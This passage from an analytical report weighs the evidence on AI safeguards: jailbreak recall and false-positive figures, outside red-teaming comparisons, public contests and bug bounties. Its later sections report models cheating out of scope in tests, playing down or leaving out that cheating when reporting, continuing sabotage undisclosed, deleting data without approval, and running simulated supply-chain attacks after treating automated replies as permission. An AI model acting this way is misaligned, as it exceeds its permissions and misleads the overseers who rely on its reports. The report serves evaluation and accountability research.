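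The simple calculation fails much more badly if the misses are not independent. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that the classifier always misses, all ten messages get through and the attack is certain to succeed. Such a jailbreak might hardly affect the measured recall. If one red-teamer in a hundred had one, and the safeguards caught 94.4 per cent of everybody else's messages, overall recall would still be 93.5 per cent. But one attacker in a hundred would complete the attack, more than seven billion times the calculated rate.

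Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that misses tend to occur together. Its monitors caught 87.7 per cent of high-risk biology cases from the prompt and 89.7 per cent from the model's answer, with an overall recall of 94.8 per cent. The overall figure is higher than either of the others, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If the two checks had missed cases independently, both would have missed only about 1.3 per cent, but they missed 5.2 per cent, four times as many. For cybersecurity the figures are 74.9, 79.8 and 80.6 per cent, so reading the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points. Some cases are hard for both checks, and attackers will look for more of them.

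OpenAI's focus on universal jailbreaks suggests that it understands the problem. The number of red-teamers who completed a whole task undetected would be more useful than recall per prompt. It would also help to know the number of prompts. With 200, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 93.5 per cent would run from about 89 to 96 per cent.

### What it costs to block more

A recall figure needs to be reported with a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, because a classifier that blocked every message would have perfect recall but be useless. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate with the recall figures in the GPT-5.6 card.

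The two rates are connected because a classifier typically gives each message a score, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. Either better detection or a lower threshold could produce that increase, and OpenAI describes its approach as more conservative. It acknowledges that the change can get in the way of legitimate users and lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models, which makes false positives less disruptive but doesn't reduce their number.

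The Astra card does include both rates for one outside test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave each model requests it thought the model should refuse and others it considered harmless. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 per cent of the first group and allowed 99 per cent of the second. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 82.9 and 95.3 per cent. Astra's safeguards let through about half the share of harmful requests that Sol's did, but blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless ones, up from 1 per cent.

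Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million biology requests are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Sol's safeguards would stop about 66 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, while Astra's would stop about 83 harmful requests and 47,000 harmless ones. For each additional harmful request stopped, Astra's safeguards would block about 2,200 more harmless ones. That might be justified if the harmful request could have contributed to a pandemic, but clearly not if it could only have produced something mildly offensive. The true number is probably lower, because a test like SecureBio's is likely to use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and most biology questions don't.

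Recall depends on the test set in the same way. OpenAI built its monitor test from difficult material, including borderline cases from real traffic, so 80.6 per cent recall in cybersecurity doesn't mean that a fifth of real attacks get through. The same monitors would have higher recall on a set of blatant requests. A developer that reports higher recall than a competitor may have a better classifier or an easier test.

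Outsiders can check false positives more easily than recall, because they need only harmless questions. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 sent multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and counted how many its classifier blocked, with an older Claude model as a control. seconds0 warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so the rates might differ on another day.

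Safety classifiers can also interfere with ordinary capability tests. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog review of that model's system card, notes that classifiers intervened in 42 per cent of cases on the FrontierBench benchmark for Fable 5, 5 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thezvi found little change in Opus 5's measured resistance to attack, and hoped this meant Anthropic had found a better classifier and not just a more lenient setting.

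### Hours of searching and what they found

The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, counted in hours on an A100, an AI chip. A single chip would have needed about 80 years. This is the largest number in the card, but it measures effort rather than outcomes, unlike refusal scores and recall, which have faults of their own. It shows that OpenAI took the search seriously, but not how well the safeguards held up, because a search of that size could find a hundred jailbreaks or none, and a bad method could waste most of the computing time.

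OpenAI also tried the best jailbreak from its search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the rate fell to zero. This is a better test than recall on single prompts because it covers the whole system over hundreds of steps. But the zero applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about and had just worked to stop. UK AISI's testers, who had inside information about the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own testing, often within hours.

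Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many there were, how severe they were, or whether the companies tested again afterward.

The Astra card shows that effort figures are hard to compare between models. It reports 200,000 GPU hours, which looks like a much smaller search, but that figure covers only one part of the red-teaming and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more per hour, so the two totals don't show which model it tested harder.

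Even the outcomes of the outside red-teaming are hard to compare. For Astra, the four companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This may be an improvement on July, but the criteria differed. The first test in July was whether an attack drew forbidden answers on several examples. In September, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block, and the testers then had to show how much of the model's ability survived. The July testers could also read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a case. For September, OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions. The safeguards may have become stronger, the criteria stricter or the attackers less well informed, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate these explanations.

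### How other cards differ

In its September card for Astra, OpenAI also added confidence intervals to some of its jailbreak tests and included SecureBio's results. The July card had a section on UK AISI's attempts to jailbreak the safeguards, but the safeguards part of the Astra card has no such section. Readers therefore have less government evidence about the safeguards of Astra, the more dangerous model and the first that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

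Anthropic is unusually specific about which cybersecurity tasks its safeguards allow. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5 with one exception. Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need to do, but not in compiled programs, where the same work is more often offensive. Anthropic later made a similar change for Claude Fable 5.1. Customers can learn more about what the product will do from this description than from a refusal score, but it is not evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

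Developers also define safeguards by reference to earlier models. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, and OpenAI reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards for its smaller GPT-6 models. The same design may perform differently on another model. OpenAI says it has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each model because their internal signals differ. Readers therefore need new test results even when the description of the safeguards hasn't changed.

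Google DeepMind divides the information between model cards and separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. Its *Model cards* page, an index of what it calls "simple, structured overviews", lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff and outside experts estimated the cost of each step in several major cyberattacks to judge how much a model could reduce it. This method addresses harm more explicitly than a list of bottlenecks does, but it does not test whether the safeguards would stop the model from contributing to an attack.

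Google has sometimes left out numbers that readers need. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety documentation, found that Google had tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for compliance with its usage policies but published only changes from earlier models, not absolute figures. If policy violations fell by half, the rate could have dropped from 20 per cent to 10 or from 0.2 per cent to 0.1.

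Absolute figures stop being useful when every model does well. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 99.78 per cent of plainly harmful requests, leaving little room for later models to show progress. Its rate of refusing harmless requests was more revealing, at 0.23 per cent, up from 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI responded to the same problem by building harder tests from cases its models were getting wrong. It warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, and that readers shouldn't compare scores across system cards unless they appear in the same table.

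### The conflict of interest

All this evidence comes from developers who want to sell their models, and a bad result could delay a launch. The developer also chooses the prompts, the graders, the criteria for success and which results to publish. It can present a flattering picture without lying, because each of these choices has several defensible options, and people who want to launch will tend to be more convinced by the ones that make the safeguards look effective.

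The Astra results show how this can happen. Astra refused 98.2 per cent of the severe biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 10.3 per cent of them. Part of that gap arose because the attacks targeted earlier models, not Astra, as OpenAI explains beside the results. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in Astra's training, and Astra did better than earlier models in a separate test where the attackers adapted to its answers. So the improvement is probably real, but smaller than the gap between the two percentages. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary that more people are likely to read, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" without mentioning how the company obtained the prompts.

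The overview also claims a "Pareto improvement" on challenging requests, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. In biology tests by both OpenAI and SecureBio, Astra refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, though the claim may be true of the requests it was based on. *GPT-6 Astra*, another review on LessWrong, similarly criticizes OpenAI's claims that the model is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. It argues that tests on mundane tasks can't support such broad conclusions, and that a company that means "better on the evals" should write that.

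The best reply to the objection is that only developers can run some of these tests. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the confidential policies of its safeguards, and they found new jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits. The four outside companies, with less access, found none that met the criteria. If the public had relied on outsiders alone, it would have heard only the reassuring result. Outsiders also can't replay a developer's private conversations or measure how its monitors handle real traffic.

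Developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had become slightly less safe in biology and that its monitors missed nearly a fifth of the cyber cases in its test. It disclosed in the *Safety overview* that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. These admissions are as credible as OpenAI's report of the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but they don't prove that a card is complete, since a company could disclose its moderate problems and withhold the worst. Still, a developer whose cards never contain bad news deserves more suspicion.

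Finally, outsiders can hold a company to its written commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) could therefore compare that promise with the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google DeepMind's index now lists one, last updated in June 2025. Some developers also have legal duties to publish, so they risk more if they stay silent or mislead.

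This kind of accountability works only for claims that someone could show to be false. A tester with the same attack and access to the product could refute OpenAI's statement that a particular jailbreak now succeeds in none of the CyberGym tasks. OpenAI's statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is much harder to refute, because the company hasn't published what would count as insufficient.

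## Comparisons by outside researchers and bug bounties

System cards are a poor way to compare companies because each developer runs different tests. Outside researchers can run identical attacks on several companies' products and score the answers the same way. Their results depend heavily on how they choose the attacks, and are hardest to interpret when every attack fails.

### Four models, 1,500 attacks

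FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, published a comparison of this kind, *AI Security Leaderboard*, in July 2026. Its researchers collected publicly known jailbreak techniques, added a few of their own, and turned them into 67 components that a program could recombine. The program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. The researchers ran all 1,500 against four models through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that programmers use.

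The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it drew harmful answers to more than 75 per cent of that domain's 72 requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it succeeded on at least four.

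| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that the two strongest models "did not fail once". That is true only of universal jailbreaks. When the researchers made each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the 36 more technical cyber requests.

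The two models' results also seem to come from different safeguards. Claude Fable 5's API blocked every one of these plain requests before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but few of the others, so the model itself had to refuse those. FAR.AI reports no matching test with harmless requests.

In biology, none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against any of the four models. A customer who cares mainly about biological misuse therefore can't use these counts to tell the models apart.

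### What a failed search rules out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible attacks would work against a model. If a tester draws *n* attacks at random, the chance that none of them works is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of attacks could still work after 1,000 random attacks have all failed. FAR.AI's components can form over 100 million valid combinations, so its result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 of them being universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

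The rule assumes that every combination was equally likely to be chosen, which is only roughly true here. FAR.AI gave each of 23 core strategies an equal share of the 1,000 attacks, about 43, and chose the other components at random. The 0.3 per cent therefore bounds the average success rate across strategies, with each strategy counted equally. If some strategies allow many more combinations than others, the upper limit would be higher than 300,000. For any single strategy, 43 failures rule out only success rates above about 7 per cent.

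The rule also assumes that the testers can recognise a successful attack. FAR.AI used three automated graders, and an answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. When staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. If the graders missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent. In biology, the graders missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 per cent and not qualify.

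The misses can't be spread so evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an earlier version of Grok. But the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than they look. FAR.AI argues that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, and its figures for Gemini and Grok support this. It has no such figures for well-defended models, because the staff found no real jailbreaks among the 200 answers they checked from older Claude and GPT models, so they couldn't measure how often the graders would miss one.

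### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the headline cost is what the researchers spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This doesn't work for a model with no jailbreaks, because it would mean dividing by zero. In an appendix, FAR.AI therefore imagines an attacker who takes candidate attacks in random order, screens each one on eight requests, tests the survivors on 103, and stops at the first that proves universal. Leaving out some detail, the calculation is

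average cost ≈ *c* × *m* × *N* / *S*

Here *c* is the API charge for one attempt, *m* the average number of attempts per candidate, *N* the number of candidates in the test, and *S* the number expected to pass. Another factor raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, since a random search is less likely to succeed when only one idea works than when several do. When no candidate succeeds, *S* is practically zero and the cost becomes infinite, so FAR.AI sets *S* to 3, following the rule of three, and reports the result as a lower bound.

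This bound depends on the size of the test, so twice as many failed attacks against the same safeguards would have doubled it. The $14,200 figure appears for both strong models in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, but it is not a measured price for any of them.

The formula gives an average, although FAR.AI describes the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who gave up after spending $1,420 would still succeed about one time in ten. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, with a budget of up to $30,000, could afford two searches at that average cost. The true average may be far higher. The estimate also covers only API charges and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

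Even for the weaker models, the cost of a jailbreak depends on how cost is defined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24 spent per jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. According to the appendix, an attacker who wants one confirmed jailbreak would spend $206 with the screening step and $954 without it.

This also affects FAR.AI's claim that the models differ "over a hundredfold". The headline figures of $58 and $14,200 differ by a factor of about 245, but they come from different calculations. Using the costs for an attacker who screens, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strong models is 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without screening, it is 15-fold to 20-fold. These are all minimum gaps, because $14,200 is a lower bound. The models rank in the same order in every version, so the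 ranking is much more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

### Attackers who choose and attackers who adapt

The expert's 500 attacks produced about six times as many universal jailbreaks as the 1,000 random ones against Grok 4.5, and thirteen times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratios per attack are twice as large because the expert made half as many attempts. Against Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones.

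Much of this advantage came from leaving out components that didn't help. The expert kept reusing a few that raised the success rate, while the random attacks often included others that made no difference or lowered it. Suppose, for example, that an attack works only if it includes two helpful components and omits two harmful ones. A program that includes each of the four with even odds would get all four choices right one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time. Someone who knows which components help would get them right every time.

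The expert found no new kinds of weakness and did best where random search was already doing well. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search may therefore be enough to show where a weak model's safeguards are weakest, but it badly understates what a skilled attacker could do there. For the two strong models, the expert's 500 failures give some extra reassurance, but the rule of three can't quantify it because one person's choices are not a random sample.

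All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI excluded methods that revise an attack after seeing how the model responds, because running a separate search for each attack would have cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed even without adaptive attacks, so the exclusion matters mainly for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. UK AISI's testers, who had inside information, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

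Cisco, a technology company that sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase or escalate after a refusal. It found that the attack success rate rose from 2.74 per cent with single prompts to 24.68 per cent in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19 to 11.16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

The models' ranking also changed. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8 per cent. Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results, and the models it tested are older than those FAR.AI tested, so these rates shouldn't be applied to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the results show that a ranking based on fixed attacks may not hold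 against attackers who adapt.

### A public contest

Offering prizes to the public is one way to get attackers who adapt. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what UK AISI calls the Agent Security Challenge. The Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents, meaning that the models could use tools (simulated ones in this case). Participants tried to make the agents break rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing private records or making a forbidden purchase. They got immediate feedback on each attempt and competed for $171,800. Automated judges scored the attempts, and staff from the British and American institutes could review disputed cases.

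Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The paper's main measure, the success rate per user session, was 12.7 per cent. Instructions hidden in outside material that the agent had to read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. For every target behaviour the organisers had chosen, at least one attack succeeded against each model.

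These rates don't directly measure how hard each model was to break. Some of the prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, which gave participants a reason to focus on easy targets. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants may already have had weeks of practice, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for participants who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, a check that FAR.AI's comparison lacked.

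For a fairer comparison, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. The UK AI Security Institute also used attacks from the contest as the basis for the weak link it reported between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097).

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, with more capable models tending to be somewhat harder to attack. If the comparison used the same 19 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, which is compatible with no link or a fairly strong one. The research paper is more cautious than the Institute and calls the correlation "non-negligible". It also points out exceptions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities but very different resistance to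 attack.

The contest is better evidence about agents that handle untrusted emails and web pages than about safeguards against weapons development, which were not its focus. Gray Swan now covers both in a continuing comparison that draws on attacks from its contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes chemical and biological safeguard tests of 54 models. In a report dated 18 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7 per cent chance of failing on a single attempt in the chemical test and 6.2 per cent in the biological test.

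A single attempt is a lenient test. If attempts were independent, which they aren't, a 5.7 per cent chance of success on each would give about a 58 per cent chance of at least one success in fifteen. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards did weaken under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies it assesses. Developers sponsored the 2025 contest, and Nvidia helped to develop 12 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks.

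### What a bug bounty measures

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report a flaw that meets the sponsor's rules. For AI safeguards, the flaw is typically a jailbreak, and the sponsor may require a universal one. The UK AI Security Institute mentions bounties as a way for companies to learn about attacks spreading on the internet. A bounty can therefore help improve a safeguard as well as test it.

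A bounty payment shows that a qualifying flaw existed and that someone was willing to report it for the money. A lack of valid submissions is much harder to interpret. For a valid submission to arrive, someone with enough skill has to hear about the bounty, decide it is worth the time, find a jailbreak within its scope, choose to report it, and convince the company that it qualifies. If any step fails, the company receives no valid submission, however weak the safeguard is.

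The prize largely determines how hard people try. Suppose a specialist can earn $150 an hour elsewhere and expects a 50 per cent chance of being paid for a jailbreak, because somebody else might report it first or the company might reject it. A $10,000 prize is then worth $5,000 to her on average, which pays for about 33 hours of work. If she expects the search to take 40 hours, she has no financial reason to start. The bounty could stay unclaimed for a year even though she could break the safeguard in one working week.

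Contest rewards can attract beginners and job-seekers as well as established professionals. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers who achieved a successful attack, and offered the ten most successful participants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version offers $300,000 in prizes, which should encourage more specialists to spend serious time on it. But criminals who expect to earn more by using or selling a jailbreak are still unlikely to take part.

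The rules can also disqualify a worrying discovery. If a bounty requires one jailbreak that gets the model to answer ten set questions, an attack that gets nine answers earns nothing, although it might be very useful to a real attacker. A bounty that covers biological misuse of a chat product may also exclude a jailbreak that works only through the API, or one that unlocks help with cyberattacks. If participants get accounts that the company has promised not to ban, the bounty tests the classifiers but not account enforcement. Ordinary accounts would make the test more realistic, but bans could drive away the people most likely to succeed.

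A company that wants credit for an unclaimed bounty should publish the prize, dates, scope and rules, how many people seriously tried, and roughly how long they spent. It should also say how many submissions it rejected and why, since ten near misses are very different evidence from ten pieces of spam. Readers could then ask, as Kaur does about red teams, how likely these people would have been to break a weak safeguard. The number of successful submissions needs the same context. If a company doubles its prize and receives twice as many valid reports, its safeguards may be as strong as before, but with more people attacking them.

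## Tests of whether a model stays within its instructions

Jailbreak tests and bug bounties check whether people can make a model do harm. An AI agent can also do harm when its user means well. For example, it might break into a system that the user told it to leave alone if breaking in is the quickest way to finish the job. A sandbox or a classifier might stop it, but the defence also depends on how the developer trained the model to behave.

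Testing whether a model stays within its instructions is harder than testing a filter. A classifier gives a message the same score whether it comes from a tester or a customer, so the tester mainly needs realistic messages. But a capable model can detect that a situation looks artificial and act differently. It can do so without planning to deceive anyone, because it may have learned in training what graders reward. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and suggests treating tests that provoke such reasoning much like tests whose questions the model has already seen.

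### Banned shortcuts

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It is supposed to hack, but only within a defined scope. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if the model took it as a shortcut to the goal and it was either out of scope or explicitly forbidden.

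All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the testing software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each based on 475 runs. The intervals here are calculated as if those runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95 per cent interval |
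|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. GPT-5.4 very likely cheats more than Claude Mythos Preview on these tasks, but the figures are too uncertain to rank models next to each other in the table. In its GPT-5.6 card, published twelve days before the study, OpenAI gave UK AISI's figures as 12 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 per cent for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order in the table. The two publications may have used different runs. UK AISI also revised its detection method several times, and that alone could have moved the figures by a few points.

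The detector was another language model, which read each run and flagged suspicious actions. UK AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the detector may have missed some cheating. That is reasonable as long as the detector rarely flagged innocent actions, and UK AISI worked to reduce such errors. The rates also come from tasks in which some hacking is allowed and some is forbidden, so a customer can't infer from them how often an agent would break the rules while preparing a spreadsheet.

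UK AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which UK AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since many models cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

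Misunderstanding can't explain every case. In a separate test, which OpenAI summarised, UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to reach impossibly good scores. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when it reported to the user. A company that relies on an agent's account of its own work should worry more about this than about the 12.6 per cent.

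Cheating also makes capability tests less reliable, because a model that cheats looks more capable than it is. UK AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and CAISI has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't consider its measurement of the model robust. OpenAI attributes the cheating to having trained the model to be more persistent, which sometimes led it to go beyond the limits of the test.

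UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of training matter more. It tested five models from two developers, which is too few to rule out a link. If UK AISI is right, developers have some control over the problem, and customers would have no reason to expect it to disappear or get worse just because models become more capable.

### Sabotage, and what a model says about being tested

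Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, UK AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research by deliberately doing the work badly in ways that could undermine the research. OpenAI's card summarises two versions of the test. In the first, the model worked as a research agent and nothing prompted it to misbehave. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage, and the model never refused to help. In the second, the model took over partway through a task where sabotage had already begun. It actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and half that of GPT-5.4. In 76 per cent of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user.

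The model showed awareness of being evaluated in 3.2 per cent of runs in the first version and 9 per cent in the second. How much this matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Take the worst case, in which it always behaves well in the runs where it recognises the test. If those runs are a share *w* of the total, and the overall rate of misconduct is *r*, the rate in the remaining runs is

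*s* = *r* / (1 − *w*)

If *r* is 1 per cent and *w* is 9 per cent, *s* is 1.1 per cent, so the awareness that UK AISI observed would barely change the result. If the model also recognised many tests without showing it, and *w* were really 90 per cent, *s* would be 10 per cent. For the version with no confirmed sabotage, the formula still gives zero, but if the model had recognised nine hundred of a thousand clean runs as tests, only the other hundred would count as evidence.

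The important quantity is how often a model recognises a test without saying so, which is much harder to measure than how often it says so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that this isn't clearly an improvement. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention it less often. If it only mentions it less often, Apollo's tests have become less trustworthy, even though the lower figure makes them look more trustworthy.

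OpenAI's own measurements make the optimistic reading harder to accept. OpenAI used a broader definition and different tasks, and found slightly more stated metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Stated metagaming also fell significantly during training in some tests. OpenAI tracks this change because a model might stop writing such thoughts in a readable form, though a fall doesn't prove that this has happened.

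Models can also be wrong about what a test is for. GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose of one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability) in about 70 per cent of samples. A model that misunderstands a test will have trouble faking the right answer, but its behaviour still isn't clear evidence of good conduct, because the model is partly responding to its mistaken idea of the test.

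Testers can reduce the problem by building tests out of real work. OpenAI took the beginnings of coding sessions from inside the company and had GPT-5.6 Sol continue them, with another model simulating the tools. A judge model asked to pick the genuine session from a pair chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol showed very little stated metagaming. It took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says they remained rare. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when staff used the model for real work, which is unusually good evidence that a conduct test measured what it was supposed to. The method covers only situations like those that already arise in OpenAI's work, so it may miss rare and more dangerous ones.

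### The simulation with GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, according to its index, the UK AI Security Institute published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, placed in a simulated cybersecurity exercise, would attack software outside that exercise. The institute ran the test before the model's public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks took place inside the simulation and touched no live systems.

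If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 complete attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would be less conclusive, because 48 runs without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent, close to Sol's observed rate.

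Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on the test, adds that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts. In some runs it attacked even though its instructions said there was no internet connection, and justified the attack as harmless or not forbidden. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear wording can't fully explain the attacks.

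Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good habit, but it offers little protection if the agent treats almost any reply as approval. This matters for companies that let agents run overnight with automatic replies.

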